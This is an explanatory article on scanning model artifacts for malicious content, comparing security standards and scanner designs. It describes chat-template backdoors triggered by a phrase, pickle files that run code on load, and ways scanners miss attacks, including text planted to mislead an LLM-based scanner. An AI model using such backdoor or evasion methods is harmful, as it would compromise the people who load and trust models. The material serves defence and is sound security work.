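# Scanning AI Model Files During Data Preparation, Fine-Tuning and Integration

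## Model files, scanners and the stages of modifying a model

Model artifact scanning inspects the files that make up an AI model for content that could harm the computer that opens them or mislead the model's users. It resembles antivirus scanning, but model files pose their own problem because some common formats hold instructions alongside the model's numbers. A computer runs those instructions while loading the file, before anyone has queried the model. Organisations that adapt models open such files frequently, often on machines that also hold confidential data and passwords to other systems.

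### From a download to a product

Suppose a company wants an AI assistant for its customer-service staff. It downloads a model from Hugging Face, the largest public hub for sharing models. The model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published its weights, the numbers learned in training. The company fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on several years of its own support tickets, then builds it into the software its staff use.

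A downloaded model is a folder of files. The weights are stored in one or more large files. A configuration file describes the network's architecture, tokenizer files contain the rules for splitting text into the units the model reads, and a chat template formats conversations the way the model learned in training. If the model has an unusual design, its developer may include Python code that the company must run to load the model.

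More files appear as the work goes on. To strip customers' names from the tickets, the data team may run a second, smaller model with its own weights and configuration. During training, the program saves a checkpoint every few hours, a snapshot of the weights and usually of its own internal state, so that the team doesn't lose a week of work in a crash. Training produces either a full new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that modifies the original model. The company may then merge the adapter into the model and convert the model to another format to run it on its own servers.

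All of these are model artifacts, which are any files that make up a model or that a program needs to load it. The support tickets are not model artifacts, although a program may store a working copy of them in a format that carries the same risks.

A hand-over point is where an artifact passes from one team, system or organisation to another. The term comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (AICM, 2025), a catalogue of 243 security objectives for AI systems. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* gives as examples the arrival of a pre-trained model from a hub, the loading of a model from an internal store (a model registry) before deployment, and an exchange between departments. The concern is that an attacker may have tampered with the source, the store or the file in transit. In the customer-service example, the same weights could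 cross several such points in a fortnight without leaving the company.

### Formats that hold only data

Saving a model turns objects in a program's memory into a file, a process called serialization. Deserialization rebuilds the objects from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides serialization formats into two types. Data-based formats allow only values in a fixed layout. Code-based formats also allow instructions for rebuilding complicated objects, which makes them more flexible and more dangerous.

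Safetensors is a simple data-based format that Hugging Face designed to replace pickle, an older code-based format. According to Docs.rs' *Safetensors*, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of its header. The header is written in JSON, a common text notation for structured data, and lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each tensor (a block of numbers). The numbers themselves fill the rest of the file. According to the *Safetensors* page of PyTorch, a major framework for training models, loading such a file cannot run arbitrary code, and a 100 MB limit on the header keeps a malformed file from exhausting the computer's memory.

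GGUF packs everything needed to run a model on a local machine into one file. According to the specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, the file starts with a short header, followed by metadata stored as named entries with declared types, a description of each tensor, and the tensor values. A GGUF file can also hold just an adapter or just a vocabulary. Developers usually build a model in PyTorch or another framework and then convert it to GGUF. A company that runs only GGUF files may therefore depend on someone, perhaps a stranger, who opened a riskier file to produce them.

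Safetensors and GGUF files contain no instructions for the computer that loads them, but both can hold text that does harm through the programs that read it. Safetensors allows a free-form entry in its header, and GGUF allows free-form descriptions and any other entries that a community of users defines. The chat template matters most here. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains that GGUF files carry this template in their metadata as a script in Jinja2, a small language for generating text.

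Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that altering a model's chat template, a script that runs every time the model produces an answer, can change the answers without changing the weights. In April 2026 they counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face but only 3,130 distinct templates, so comparing a template with the original developer's version is a realistic precaution. The software that runs the template can also have flaws. An earlier vulnerability in llama-cpp-python, a library for running GGUF models, let a template execute code on the host computer because the library did not sandbox it. Sandboxing fixes that flaw, but it doesn't stop a template from using the template language as intended to insert misleading text into the model's input.

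Files that accompany the weights need the same caution. A model folder may hold weights in safetensors format alongside a Python file that the loading program runs, and safetensors does not protect against code in that file.

### How a pickle loads

Pickle, Python's built-in serialization format, is the main code-based format for models and is still widely used. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle-based model files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month. The share is probably higher among older repositories, which the sample excluded, because safetensors became common only gradually.

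A file's name alone does not show whether it contains a pickle. The hub had no usable scan result for 1,266 files with suspicious name endings, so Qin and colleagues checked them separately. They found that 685 relied on pickle, 580 did not, and one was inaccessible.

Many pickles are stored inside larger files. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, an ordinary PyTorch file (.pt or .pth by convention) is a ZIP archive. The raw numbers are in separate entries, and a pickle named data.pkl describes how to assemble them. To load the model, the framework finds the pickle in the archive, and Python interprets it to create the objects that form the model. A scanner that looks in a different place from the framework can miss the pickle that the framework loads.

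Comments in Python's source code, mirrored at remotebranch.eu, define a pickle as a program for a virtual machine, a simple computer imitated in software. The machine has a stack, which is a pile of objects that instructions add to and take from, and a memo, which is a numbered list of objects it may need again. The instruction set has no loops or conditions, so the machine executes each instruction once, in order, until it reaches one named STOP. It then returns whatever is on the stack.

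The Python documentation's *pickletools* page lists the instructions that rebuild the pair (1, 2):

| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 3 | Notes which version of the format follows | empty |
| BININT1 1 | Places the number 1 on the stack | 1 |
| BININT1 2 | Places the number 2 on the stack | 1, 2 |
| TUPLE2 | Takes both numbers and puts back a pair | (1, 2) |
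| BINPUT 0 | Records the pair in the memo under number 0 | (1, 2) |
| STOP | Ends the program and returns the pair | |

A pickle can be dangerous because of a small group of instructions that let Python programs save objects more complicated than numbers and lists. Qin and colleagues sort these instructions by their effect. An import instruction fetches a function or class by name. An invoke instruction calls it, using values from the stack. An alter instruction changes an existing object, such as by adding an entry to a dictionary. Legitimate model files need all three kinds. For example, a typical PyTorch weights file imports a function that reassembles tensors, invokes it once per tensor and adds the results to a dictionary.

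The Python documentation's *pickle* page gives a harmless example of the same mechanism. When loaded, a very short pickle imports a function that passes commands to the operating system and calls it with a command that prints "hello world" on the screen. The machine cannot distinguish a harmless command from a damaging one and would carry out either.

Pickle stores a function only as its name and the name of its module, and the computer that loads the file supplies the code from its own installed libraries. A malicious pickle can therefore be tiny and contain nothing that resembles a virus. The evidence is in the names it imports and what it does with them, so a general antivirus program is a poor substitute for a scanner that understands the format. Altering existing objects leaves even fainter evidence, because a pickle can change objects outside the model, including ones that the rest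 of the running program relies on.

In Python 2.3, released in 2003, the language's developers gave up "any pretense" that loading pickles from untrusted parties might be secure, according to comments in the source code. The current documentation tells users to load only pickles they trust. *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, by Trail of Bits, a security firm that makes a pickle scanner, ends by advising readers to avoid pickle altogether and choose models in safer formats such as safetensors.

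For those who cannot avoid it, a restricted loader lowers the risk. It accepts only functions on a preset list, called an allowlist. PyTorch has used one by default since version 2.6, under the setting `weights_only`. Its developers warn that the restricted loader does not stop a file from crashing or overloading the program, and they cannot rule out that a crafted file could corrupt memory. Some older checkpoints contain a whole model object instead of a plain table of weights, and for these the developers recommend turning the restriction off. A single environment variable can also turn it off for every loading call that does not specify the setting. Checking whether a company loads its files safely therefore requires looking at how its programs call the loader, not just at its PyTorch version.

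Because the instructions in a pickle file run in a fixed order, a program can list them without executing any of them. The pickletools program does this, and the Python documentation describes it as the safer option for a file from an untrusted source. A static scan likewise inspects a file without loading or running it, but the scanner must also judge which of the listed operations are dangerous. Scanners differ considerably in how they do this.

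### Scans, hashes, signatures and behavioural tests

A team that says it has "checked" a model could mean any of several procedures, which the AICM lists under separate control numbers.

| Check | Question | What it requires | AICM control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | Is the content dangerous? | The file, and rules for what counts as dangerous | MDS-02 |
| Hash comparison | Has the file changed? | A fingerprint of the same file from an earlier date | MDS-08 |
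| Signature check | Who vouches for the file? | A reliable link between a signing key and its owner | MDS-09 |
| Behavioural test | What does the model do? | A running model, test inputs and an isolated computer | MDS-12, among others |

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. In practice, any change to the file produces a different hash. A match shows that the file is the one the company had before, but a file that was malicious when downloaded will also keep matching. Fine-tuning and conversion change the contents on purpose, so the company has no earlier hash for the new file and cannot check it against the hash of the original download. Every step that produces a new artifact therefore requires a new hash, and a new scan before anyone treats that hash as identifying a good file.

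A digital signature also identifies who signed a file. The developer signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to confirm who signed it and that it has not changed since. A valid signature is strong evidence that the file is not an impostor's altered copy of a well-known model, but it is no evidence that the developer acted in good faith or that the training machines were free of attackers before the file was signed.

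A static scan for dangerous instructions cannot detect a model trained to give bad advice whenever a certain phrase appears, because the model's weights are ordinary numbers. Behavioural tests can reveal the problem because they run the model, but only if the testers happen to use the phrase. In the experiments of Fogel and colleagues, the altered templates cut factual accuracy from 90% to 15% on average when the trigger phrase was present and caused no measurable loss without it, so the models would have passed a standard set of test questions.

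A model file can be unsafe to open even if the model behaves well. In *ModelScan*, a walkthrough for the SANS Internet Storm Center, McRee (2025) modified a working sentiment-analysis model by adding a command that read McRee's own Google Cloud credentials. The altered model ran the command and still returned the expected prediction. ModelScan, the free scanner used in the walkthrough, flagged the file as critical. This one hand-made case doesn't measure how often the tool succeeds, but it illustrates why the order of the checks matters. A behavioural test has to load the model, so it should come after the scan and run on an isolated computer, as the Cloud Security Alliance also advises for any analysis that executes a model.

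### Stages of the work and the roles in it

Data preparation means gathering, cleaning, labelling and converting the material the model will learn from. It often involves other people's models, such as one that removes names from support tickets. It can also involve pickle where it is easy to miss, because some files from NumPy, the usual Python library for arrays of numbers, need it to load. Fine-tuning runs from loading the base model to writing the final weights or adapter, and includes every checkpoint in between. Integration makes that result a working part of a product, and includes merging, conversion, storage, deployment and connection to other software.

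McRee reports that Protect AI, the company behind ModelScan, recommends scanning pre-trained models before loading them, scanning again after training in case an attack has compromised the new model, and scanning once more before deployment in case someone has tampered with the stored file. This schedule fits these stages fairly well. Protect AI also sells scanning products, so it has an interest in frequent scans, but each of its reasons holds regardless. The recommendation is easiest to overlook during data preparation, because helper models never reach the product and a team that thinks of scanning as a release check may never scan them.

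Responsibility for the scans depends on who does the work. The AICM distinguishes five roles, three of which recur as a model is modified. A model provider develops, trains and distributes models. An application provider builds applications for end users on top of models. An orchestrated service provider runs the platform between the two, which enterprises use to integrate and govern their models. The other two roles are the AI customer, who uses the finished services, and the cloud service provider, who supplies the computing infrastructure.

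The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines indicate which work belongs to each role. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* assign training data selection, training, validation and testing to model providers. The *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* list deployment infrastructure, connections between systems and the monitoring of services in operation.

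The company with the customer-service assistant would probably call itself an application provider, but it does a model provider's work for part of the project. The definition of a model provider covers "foundational or fine-tuned" models, a wording that the Alliance kept in the *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026). The definition also mentions distribution, so a company that keeps its fine-tuned model to itself fits it imperfectly. The label still matters, because the guidelines for application providers mark MDS-01, the control on the security of the training pipeline, as not applicable. The entry includes two brief shared instructions, one on securing configurations and credentials and one on logging and monitoring, but addresses them to model providers and cloud service providers. A company that fine-tunes models but thinks of itself only as an application provider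 could easily overlook them, so it should also read the model provider's guidelines.

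## What published standards ask organisations to scan

The AICM devotes one control, MDS-02, to model artifact scanning. Version 1.1, which the Cloud Security Alliance released in June 2026, requires an organisation to look for vulnerabilities and attacks in its model artifacts at "each step of the service lifecycle" and at every hand-over point. The organisation must also regularly review and update its policies, procedures and technical measures for scanning.

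An attack is something a person planted in the file, such as a command that runs when the file loads. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit later, and an honest developer may publish one by accident. A scanner that looks only for planted commands therefore covers only part of the control.

### Who has to follow it

The Cloud Security Alliance is a non-profit organisation, not a regulator, and its *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) says that organisations "can use" the matrix. The MDS-02 control becomes an obligation only when a customer writes it into a contract or an organisation seeks a certification that relies on it.

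CyberSecTools' *Cloud Security Alliance AI Controls Matrix*, an entry in a directory of security tools, describes how an organisation can seek Level 1 certification by answering a questionnaire whose questions correspond to the controls and submitting it to the Alliance's STAR Registry. Companies can also use the questionnaire to assess themselves or a supplier, so a buyer who receives a completed one should ask who filled it in.

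Version 1.1 of the AI Controls Matrix has 247 control objectives, up from 243. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) stressed the assessment, audit and mapping materials that come with the objectives. These materials matter a great deal for MDS-02, because the control is two sentences long. Bregkou (2026), in *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, lists a dedicated Model Security domain among the update's features, but the domain already appears in Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3*. Organisations that adopted an earlier version should therefore check which Model Security controls they have already agreed to meet.

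### What the Alliance asks of each role

Model providers and application providers share four instructions under MDS-02. Two cover logging results and responding to a finding, and the other two cover the scan itself.

The first is about choosing scanners. The Cloud Security Alliance tells both roles to research periodically which attacks "have been proven detectable in model files", and to make sure that their scanners are up to date on those attacks and "tested for accuracy". The instruction covers only attacks that someone has already shown a scanner can find. An organisation that follows it could still have no defence against other attacks, so it also needs protection that does not depend on detection, such as a file format that cannot hold code.

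Testing for accuracy is the more demanding half of that instruction. Someone has to run the scanner on known malicious and known harmless files and count its mistakes. A supplier's statement that its product supports pickle files is not enough. The Alliance does not specify who should run the test, so a small company can rely on published tests if they cover the formats it uses.

The second instruction is to scan models in production periodically, "according to risk", and especially models that process user data. Rescanning can find problems even in a file the organisation hasn't changed, because someone else may have tampered with it, or a scanner with newer rules may detect something that an older version missed.

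Each role also has its own entry, which names the moments when a scan should take place.

| Role | When to scan | The Alliance's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | After training or fine-tuning, before storage in a registry | The training data or environment may have introduced an attack, and the scan records a clean state |
| Application provider | On acquiring a pre-trained model | The model comes from a hub or another third party |
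| Application provider | On loading a model from a registry, before deployment | An attacker may have compromised the registry |
| Application provider | When a model passes between organisations or departments | An attack may have entered at the source or during the transfer |
| Orchestrated service provider | "Not Applicable" | None |

A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model would scan it too late if it followed only the model provider's entry. That entry starts after training, but the company has to open the download before training. If the file contains a malicious pickle, the pickle will have run on the training machine before the recommended scan. The general wording of MDS-02 covers the download, since acquiring a model is both a step and a hand-over, but the specific instruction to scan it appears only in the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for application providers.

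Both entries also omit helper models, training checkpoints, merging an adapter and converting a model to another format. The phrase "each step of the service lifecycle" is broad enough to include them all, but a team that works from the list of examples will probably overlook them.

The reason given for the scan after training also overstates what the scan can detect. A static scan can find code that a compromised training machine inserted into the saved file, but it cannot show that "nothing in the training data" introduced an attack, because poisoned data changes only the weights.

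The Cloud Security Alliance's documents conflict on whether MDS-02 applies to orchestrated service providers, the platform operators. The Alliance's implementation guidelines mark the control as not applicable to them, but its auditing guidelines for the same role contain thirteen points for it. One is whether the provider has a documented scanning procedure for the stages where it handles the model, such as deployment, orchestration and storage. Under the last point, the control is inapplicable only if the provider does not handle model artifacts.

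The auditing guidelines have the better rule because they base the duty on what a company does with the files, not on what it calls itself. The implementation guidelines come close to the same rule under another control, MDS-13, where the Alliance tells orchestrated service providers to ensure before deployment that models contain no malicious code, which is hard to do without some kind of scan. Even so, a company that uploads its customer-service model to such a platform should not assume that the platform will scan it, because the operator could cite the implementation guidelines to defend not scanning. The two companies should settle the question in their contract.

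### Hash checks, signatures and secure formats

Three neighbouring controls deal with the same files as MDS-02 but require different work at different times.

| Control | When it applies | Maximum interval | Providers that receive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-02, scanning | At each lifecycle step and hand-over point, and periodically in production | None stated | Model and application providers |
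| MDS-08, hash checks | Regularly, and after a change of hands | One year | Model, application and orchestrated service providers |
| MDS-09, signatures | At every change of hands and every loading from storage | Not needed, as each event triggers a check | Model, application, orchestrated and cloud service providers |
| MDS-13, secure formats | When saving a model, and before loading it into production | None stated | Model, application and orchestrated service providers |

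MDS-08 is the only one of the four with a deadline. An organisation must compare the hashes of its model checkpoints at least once a year "or" after they change hands. Read literally, the "or" might let an organisation choose between the two, but the Cloud Security Alliance's auditing guidelines for orchestrated service providers use "and", so doing both is safer. Model providers must also record a new hash and version number in a log that nobody can alter whenever they change the model. A company that scans its fine-tuned model at the same time and stores the result with the hash can later prove exactly which file it scanned.

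MDS-09 applies to more companies than MDS-02, and applies more often. The Cloud Security Alliance wants software to verify signatures automatically each time it loads a model, and wants each signing key to be clearly linked to its owner. The OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source software security, has published a common format for these signatures, called OpenSSF Model Signing.

Maruseac, a member of Google's open-source security team, and other contributors to that project recommend verifying a model's signature when a developer uploads the model to a hub, when a company selects it for deployment, and when someone uses it as input for another model. The third check is useful for anyone who fine-tunes or merges models because it comes at the start of their work.

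The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026) proposes signed claims that record where a model came from and how it has been modified. Recipients decide which signers to trust, and can reduce that trust if a claim turns out to be false. These claims help an organisation trace a problem and respond to it, but a false claim with a valid signature will pass the signature check until someone discovers it is false. Scanning does not depend on trust in the signer, so neither control can replace the other.

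In MDS-13, the Cloud Security Alliance tells model providers to adopt secure formats, such as safetensors, to remove the danger rather than detect it. Application providers and orchestrated service providers must verify that a model is in a secure format before they load it into production. The control is less useful to a company that adapts models. It applies only "where applicable", which leaves room for older checkpoints that exist only as pickles, and the check before production comes too late to protect the training machine.

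A fifth control, MDS-12, covers open models and provides a second basis for scanning. In it, the Cloud Security Alliance tells application providers to examine an open model's code and weights without executing them, and to observe the model running in isolation. The control is "Not Applicable" for model providers. If a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and counts itself purely as a model provider, neither this instruction nor the one to scan on acquisition would apply to it.

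### How other standards compare

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free security standards, sets out 191 requirements in its *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)*. Each is written so that an assessor can verify it. Level 1 is a baseline for every AI system, Level 2 suits systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for high-assurance settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP advises most production systems to aim for at least Level 2.

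The standard's chapter on the model lifecycle, *C3 Model Lifecycle Management & Change Control*, relies on signatures and hashes. In its April 2026 text, Level 1 requires authorised parties to sign all model artifacts. Software must then check the signatures and hashes on deployment and on loading, and reject any file that fails. The chapter counts weights, configurations, tokenizers, base models, fine-tuned models, adapters, and safety or policy models as artifacts. MDS-02 has no such list, and an organisation could use this one to decide what to scan. The organisation would need to add chat templates and bundled Python code, which the list does not name.

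OWASP is also more precise than the Alliance about what to do during fine-tuning. At Level 2, a team must sign and verify any reward model before a training run. A reward model scores another model's answers during training, and OWASP warns that teams often treat it as fixed infrastructure rather than as a file that someone could alter. At Level 3, where fine-tuning has several stages, the team must verify the output of each stage before the next one uses it and register intermediate checkpoints as separate artifacts. If a team compresses a model after training, Level 2 requires it to repeat the safety tests on the compressed file, because results for one file do not apply to another.

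These lifecycle requirements have the usual limit of signatures, since an attacker who already controls the training machine may get an altered checkpoint signed. The chapter does not require scanning file contents. However, OWASP covers model supply-chain security in a separate chapter, so the omission reflects a difference in how the two organisations arrange their standards and does not prove that OWASP considers scanning unnecessary.

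Government guidance is broader and less prescriptive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) issued its advice on AI supply chains with seven partner agencies, from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026. The advice leaves organisations to set their own priorities after a risk assessment. For models, it recommends validation on retrieval, formats that cannot execute code, restricted loading settings, and hashes and signatures. It also recommends keeping a registry of approved versions and testing each new version before approving it. The agencies consider secure formats an easy choice because they "rarely have significant downsides".

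The same guidance directly addresses data preparation, which the AICM's scanning guidelines do not. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to put external data on isolated systems, scan it automatically for malicious content and other problems, and move it inside only after it has passed. This advice is about datasets, but the same isolated systems would also work for the helper models that arrive with them. The agencies also acknowledge the limits of detection, citing research from 2025 in which malicious model files continued to reach popular sharing platforms without triggering the platforms' security checks.

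The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, separates model generation, which includes training, fine-tuning and storage, from model integration and consumption. A company that fine-tunes a model and builds it into a product takes part in both, which makes this division an easier starting point than the AICM's roles. The coalition's *Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026), approved in June 2025 and posted the following March, calls for continuous monitoring and cooperation among everyone involved.

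There is broad agreement that a single check on arrival is not enough. A table in RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* lists the integrity of models and artifacts under all four phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment and operation. There is less agreement on whether scanning is an essential measure. AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, ranks it lower than the Alliance does. The copy at myctrl.tools lists scanning AI artifacts for vulnerabilities before deployment as a supplemental measure that an organisation "may include".

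### What the standards leave undefined

None of these documents sets a fixed interval for scanning model files. MDS-02 uses "regularly", "periodically" and "according to risk". The Alliance does set intervals for other checks, with its yearly hash comparison and, under a control on adversarial attacks, a review of each model's security at least every six months. OWASP's lifecycle chapter mostly ties signature and hash checks to events, such as loading a file, rather than to a schedule. Scanning at such events is a good minimum too, but organisations would still need to decide how often to rescan a model that stays in production untouched for a year.

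The standards don't name any scanners either. OWASP states that its standard is "not a tool recommendation list", and the AICM is vendor-neutral. This is reasonable, because products change faster than standards do and a named product would gain a commercial advantage. However, two companies can both report that they scan their models even if one company's tool reads chat templates and the other's opens only pickles. To compare them, a customer has to ask which formats each scanner inspects.

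The most serious omission is a minimum accuracy. The Alliance requires scanners to be tested but sets no pass mark, reference collection of test files or limit on false alarms. A company could therefore meet the wording of MDS-02 with a tested scanner that misses most malicious files. The control also has no rule for a scan that ends without a verdict, although the Alliance does ask companies to keep track of errors.

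## How scanners examine a model file

The standards require organisations to scan model files but do not explain how a scan works. Most static scanners identify the format, unpack the file, find the instructions inside, read them without running them, apply rules and report the result, in that order. The tools differ most in their rules, but even good rules cannot catch dangerous content that an earlier step missed.

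### From a file to a verdict

A scanner first has to determine a file's format. A file ending in .bin may be in PyTorch, safetensors or ONNX format (ONNX is used to move models between frameworks), so a scanner that relies on the extension may apply the wrong rules or skip the file. According to Promptfoo's *Model Scanning*, the scanner ModelAudit detects the format of .bin files automatically.

The scanner then opens any archive. PyTorch usually stores its pickle in a ZIP archive, while the NeMo framework uses a TAR archive. One archive can contain another, so the scanner has to repeat this step until nothing is left to open. It also needs limits, because a small archive can expand to an enormous size and overload the computer. ModelAudit checks for such archives and by default limits each scan to 300 seconds, which may be too short for a very large model.

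Next, the scanner has to find every pickle, since a file or folder may contain several. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found that ModelScan missed one malicious file because it stopped its analysis too early. They also found two harmless models, built with the MeloTTS library, that load a second pickle only when someone uses them. A scan should therefore cover the whole model folder, not just the main weights file.

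The scanner then lists each pickle's instructions without executing them, as the pickletools program does. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the hub uses pickletools to extract the names of the functions and classes that a file imports, displays them beside the file and highlights any that look suspicious. Trail of Bits' scanner, Fickling, also reconstructs the structure of the pickle's program, so an analyst can see which values each function would receive. But routine steps can make the few that matter hard to find, as Qin and colleagues point out.

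After applying its rules, the scanner reports its findings to a person and returns a number called an exit code to any program that started the scan. The codes below come from Promptfoo, Protect AI's description of ModelScan, and PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, which documents the free scanner PickleScan.

| Outcome | PickleScan | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
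|---|---|---|---|
| Scan finished, nothing found | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scan finished, problem found | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Scan failed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| No file that the tool could scan | Not listed | 3 | 2 |

A scan that ends without a verdict is incomplete and does not show that a file is clean. A company that blocks files only when the exit code is 1 would let through every file its scanner failed to read. ModelScan lists the files it skipped only if the user asks it to.

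### Rules based on names

ModelScan uses a denylist, a list of functions to flag. This method is fast and usually raises few false alarms, because most functions in legitimate models are not on the list. It typically errs by missing attacks that use unlisted functions. Trail of Bits argues that a complete denylist would have to cover virtually every Python library, which is impossible in practice. To demonstrate this, it uploaded a test file with a dangerous import to Hugging Face, and the hub's scanners did not detect it.

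Longer lists would solve only part of the problem. ModelScan missed nine malicious files in the tests by Kellas and colleagues. Five used functions that were not on its list, which an update could fix. Three others fetched additional harmful content while loading, so that content was not in the instructions ModelScan examined.

PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines a denylist with an allowlist of functions it considers safe. It can therefore warn about functions on neither list, which a pure denylist would let pass. This makes it better at catching new attacks but also produces many false alarms, because machine-learning libraries define thousands of harmless functions. In one of Qin and colleagues' samples, PickleScan flagged about a quarter of the harmless files.

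An analyst may also learn little about the danger from a warning about an unknown function. Qin and colleagues built two test attacks in which earlier instructions changed what a later instruction would import. PickleScan flagged both files because it did not recognise one of the imports, but it did not identify the dangerous function that would run. An analyst who looked only at the reported name might have dismissed the warning. Hugging Face acknowledges that it maintains its lists on a best-effort basis, and leaves the decision about each file to the user.

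Fickling uses an allowlist and flags everything else. Trail of Bits considers an import safe only if it meets four conditions:

- It cannot run code or cause code to run.
- It cannot read or change the attributes or items of an object.
- It cannot import other Python objects or obtain references to them.
- It cannot start another round of deserialization.

The company examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and added the harmless imports it found to an allowlist for machine learning. An allowlist can stop a new attack because it flags any function that isn't listed. Its typical error is a false alarm on a legitimate model that needs an unlisted function.

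The number of false alarms depends heavily on which list is active. Trail of Bits reported that Fickling correctly passed 99% of safe files with the machine-learning list. Qin and colleagues tested Fickling with a default list that permits only a few basic Python types, and it flagged more than 99% of the harmless files. Both results can be correct, but a company that runs the default list will get far more false alarms than the Trail of Bits result suggests.

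### Classifiers trained on file features

SafePickle does not use a list of functions. Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026), in *SafePickle*, trained classifiers, which are programs that learn to sort examples into groups, on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. For each file, they calculated how often each type of pickle instruction occurs:

*frequency of an instruction = its number of occurrences ÷ the total number of instructions*

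The pickle that rebuilds the pair (1, 2), for example, has six instructions. The instruction that places a small number on the stack occurs twice, so its frequency is 2/6, or about 33%. Each of the other four types occurs once and has a frequency of about 17%. The classifier receives only these percentages.

The method is quick, needs no list for each library, and does not depend on anyone having identified a dangerous function. But the instruction frequencies don't include function names or the values passed to the functions, so the classifier can't distinguish two files with the same mix of instructions, even if one calls a harmless function and the other a dangerous one. It also can't point an analyst to a specific suspicious function.

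Another weakness is that a classifier learns what is normal from its training files, and other collections may differ. The best SafePickle classifier wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless files in its own collection, but about 39% in Kellas and colleagues' collection. A company would need to test such a tool on models like its own before relying on it. Ohayon and colleagues leave for future work how well their method resists attackers who deliberately change the mix of instructions.

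### Judging a function in context

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, examines what a file does with each function. It works in four steps:

1. The framework's own loader opens the file and finds the pickle. DITTO intercepts the pickle before Python can run it.
2. DITTO simulates the pickle's instructions. It performs the routine ones, but replaces the result of any risky operation with a placeholder that records the function, its inputs and the earlier steps it depended on.
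3. DITTO discards the steps that have no connection to a risky operation. In the test files, this cut the average record from 2,995 steps to 404.
4. A large language model reads the remaining steps, decides whether they fit the normal rebuilding of a model, and explains its decision.

DITTO also uses an allowlist, but only to select functions for closer examination. A function outside the list does not by itself make a file malicious. Because DITTO tracks changes made by earlier instructions, it can follow attacks in which an import's name reveals little.

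Its typical errors come mainly from the last step. Qin and colleagues examined 20 false alarms from three test runs. In 13 cases, the record contained too little information to show that the file was harmless. In the other seven, the language model's output described harmless behaviour but still labelled the file malicious. The choice of language model also matters. When the researchers replaced their default model with GPT-4.1-nano, the scanner missed 24 of 92 malicious files, although the missed files were demonstrations that did no real damage, such as running a command to print a message.

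An attacker could also put text in a file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this in a preliminary test and DITTO still detected the attack, but one test is weak evidence that it would withstand a determined attacker. DITTO's default setup also sends the extracted steps to an outside service, which a company may not want for a confidential model. On average, DITTO took about four seconds per file, compared with a quarter of a second or less for the three list-based scanners.

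### One harmless file, different verdicts

YOLO11, an image-recognition model published by Ultralytics, shows how these methods differ. Its pickle uses `getattr`, a standard Python function that returns the part of an object with a given name. An attacker could use `getattr` to reach a dangerous function, but YOLO11 uses it to retrieve the normal calculation routine of its object-detection component.

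| Scanner | What decides the verdict | Verdict on YOLO11 |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | The name `getattr` is on its denylist | Unsafe |
| PickleScan | The name `getattr` counts as dangerous | Unsafe |
| Fickling | The name `getattr` is not on its allowlist | Unsafe |
| SafePickle | The mix of instructions in the whole file | Not reported; the name has no effect |
| DITTO | The file uses `getattr` to rebuild a normal part of the model | Harmless |

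Fickling's machine-learning list would not solve this problem, because `getattr` reads attributes and so fails the second of the four conditions. An exception for `getattr` would allow YOLO11, but also a malicious file that uses the same function.

A company that fine-tunes models may encounter this false alarm itself. Ohayon and colleagues note that Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, automatically saves training settings in a pickle called training_args.bin, which also uses `getattr`. Kellas and colleagues found pickles of training settings alongside fine-tuned versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, even though the developers released the original models in safetensors format. If staff see the same warning after every training run, they may ignore it. They should instead check what the function does in the file and record why they accepted it.

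Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains that the security company JFrog also designed its scanner to reduce such false alarms, because code inside a model file is not always malicious.

### Reading what the loader reads

A scanner must find and interpret the same content as the program that will load the model. Frameworks accept several kinds of archive and compression, and each framework has its own way of finding the pickle inside. If a scanner's developers write separate code for this, the scanner and the framework can interpret the same file differently.

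Such a disagreement can cause a false negative, where the scanner inspects harmless content and reports a dangerous file as clean. It can also cause an incomplete scan, where the scanner can't open a file that the framework can load. Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on seven malicious files that other researchers designed to exploit these differences. None of the scanners could scan any of them, so the quality of their rules made no difference.

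DITTO avoids most of this problem by using the framework's own loader to find the pickle. The user still has to choose the right loader, because DITTO otherwise guesses it from the file extension. DITTO also runs the framework's code on an untrusted file before the analysis begins. Qin and colleagues assume that this code is trustworthy, but an undiscovered flaw could expose the computer to attack, so it makes sense to run the scan on an isolated machine.

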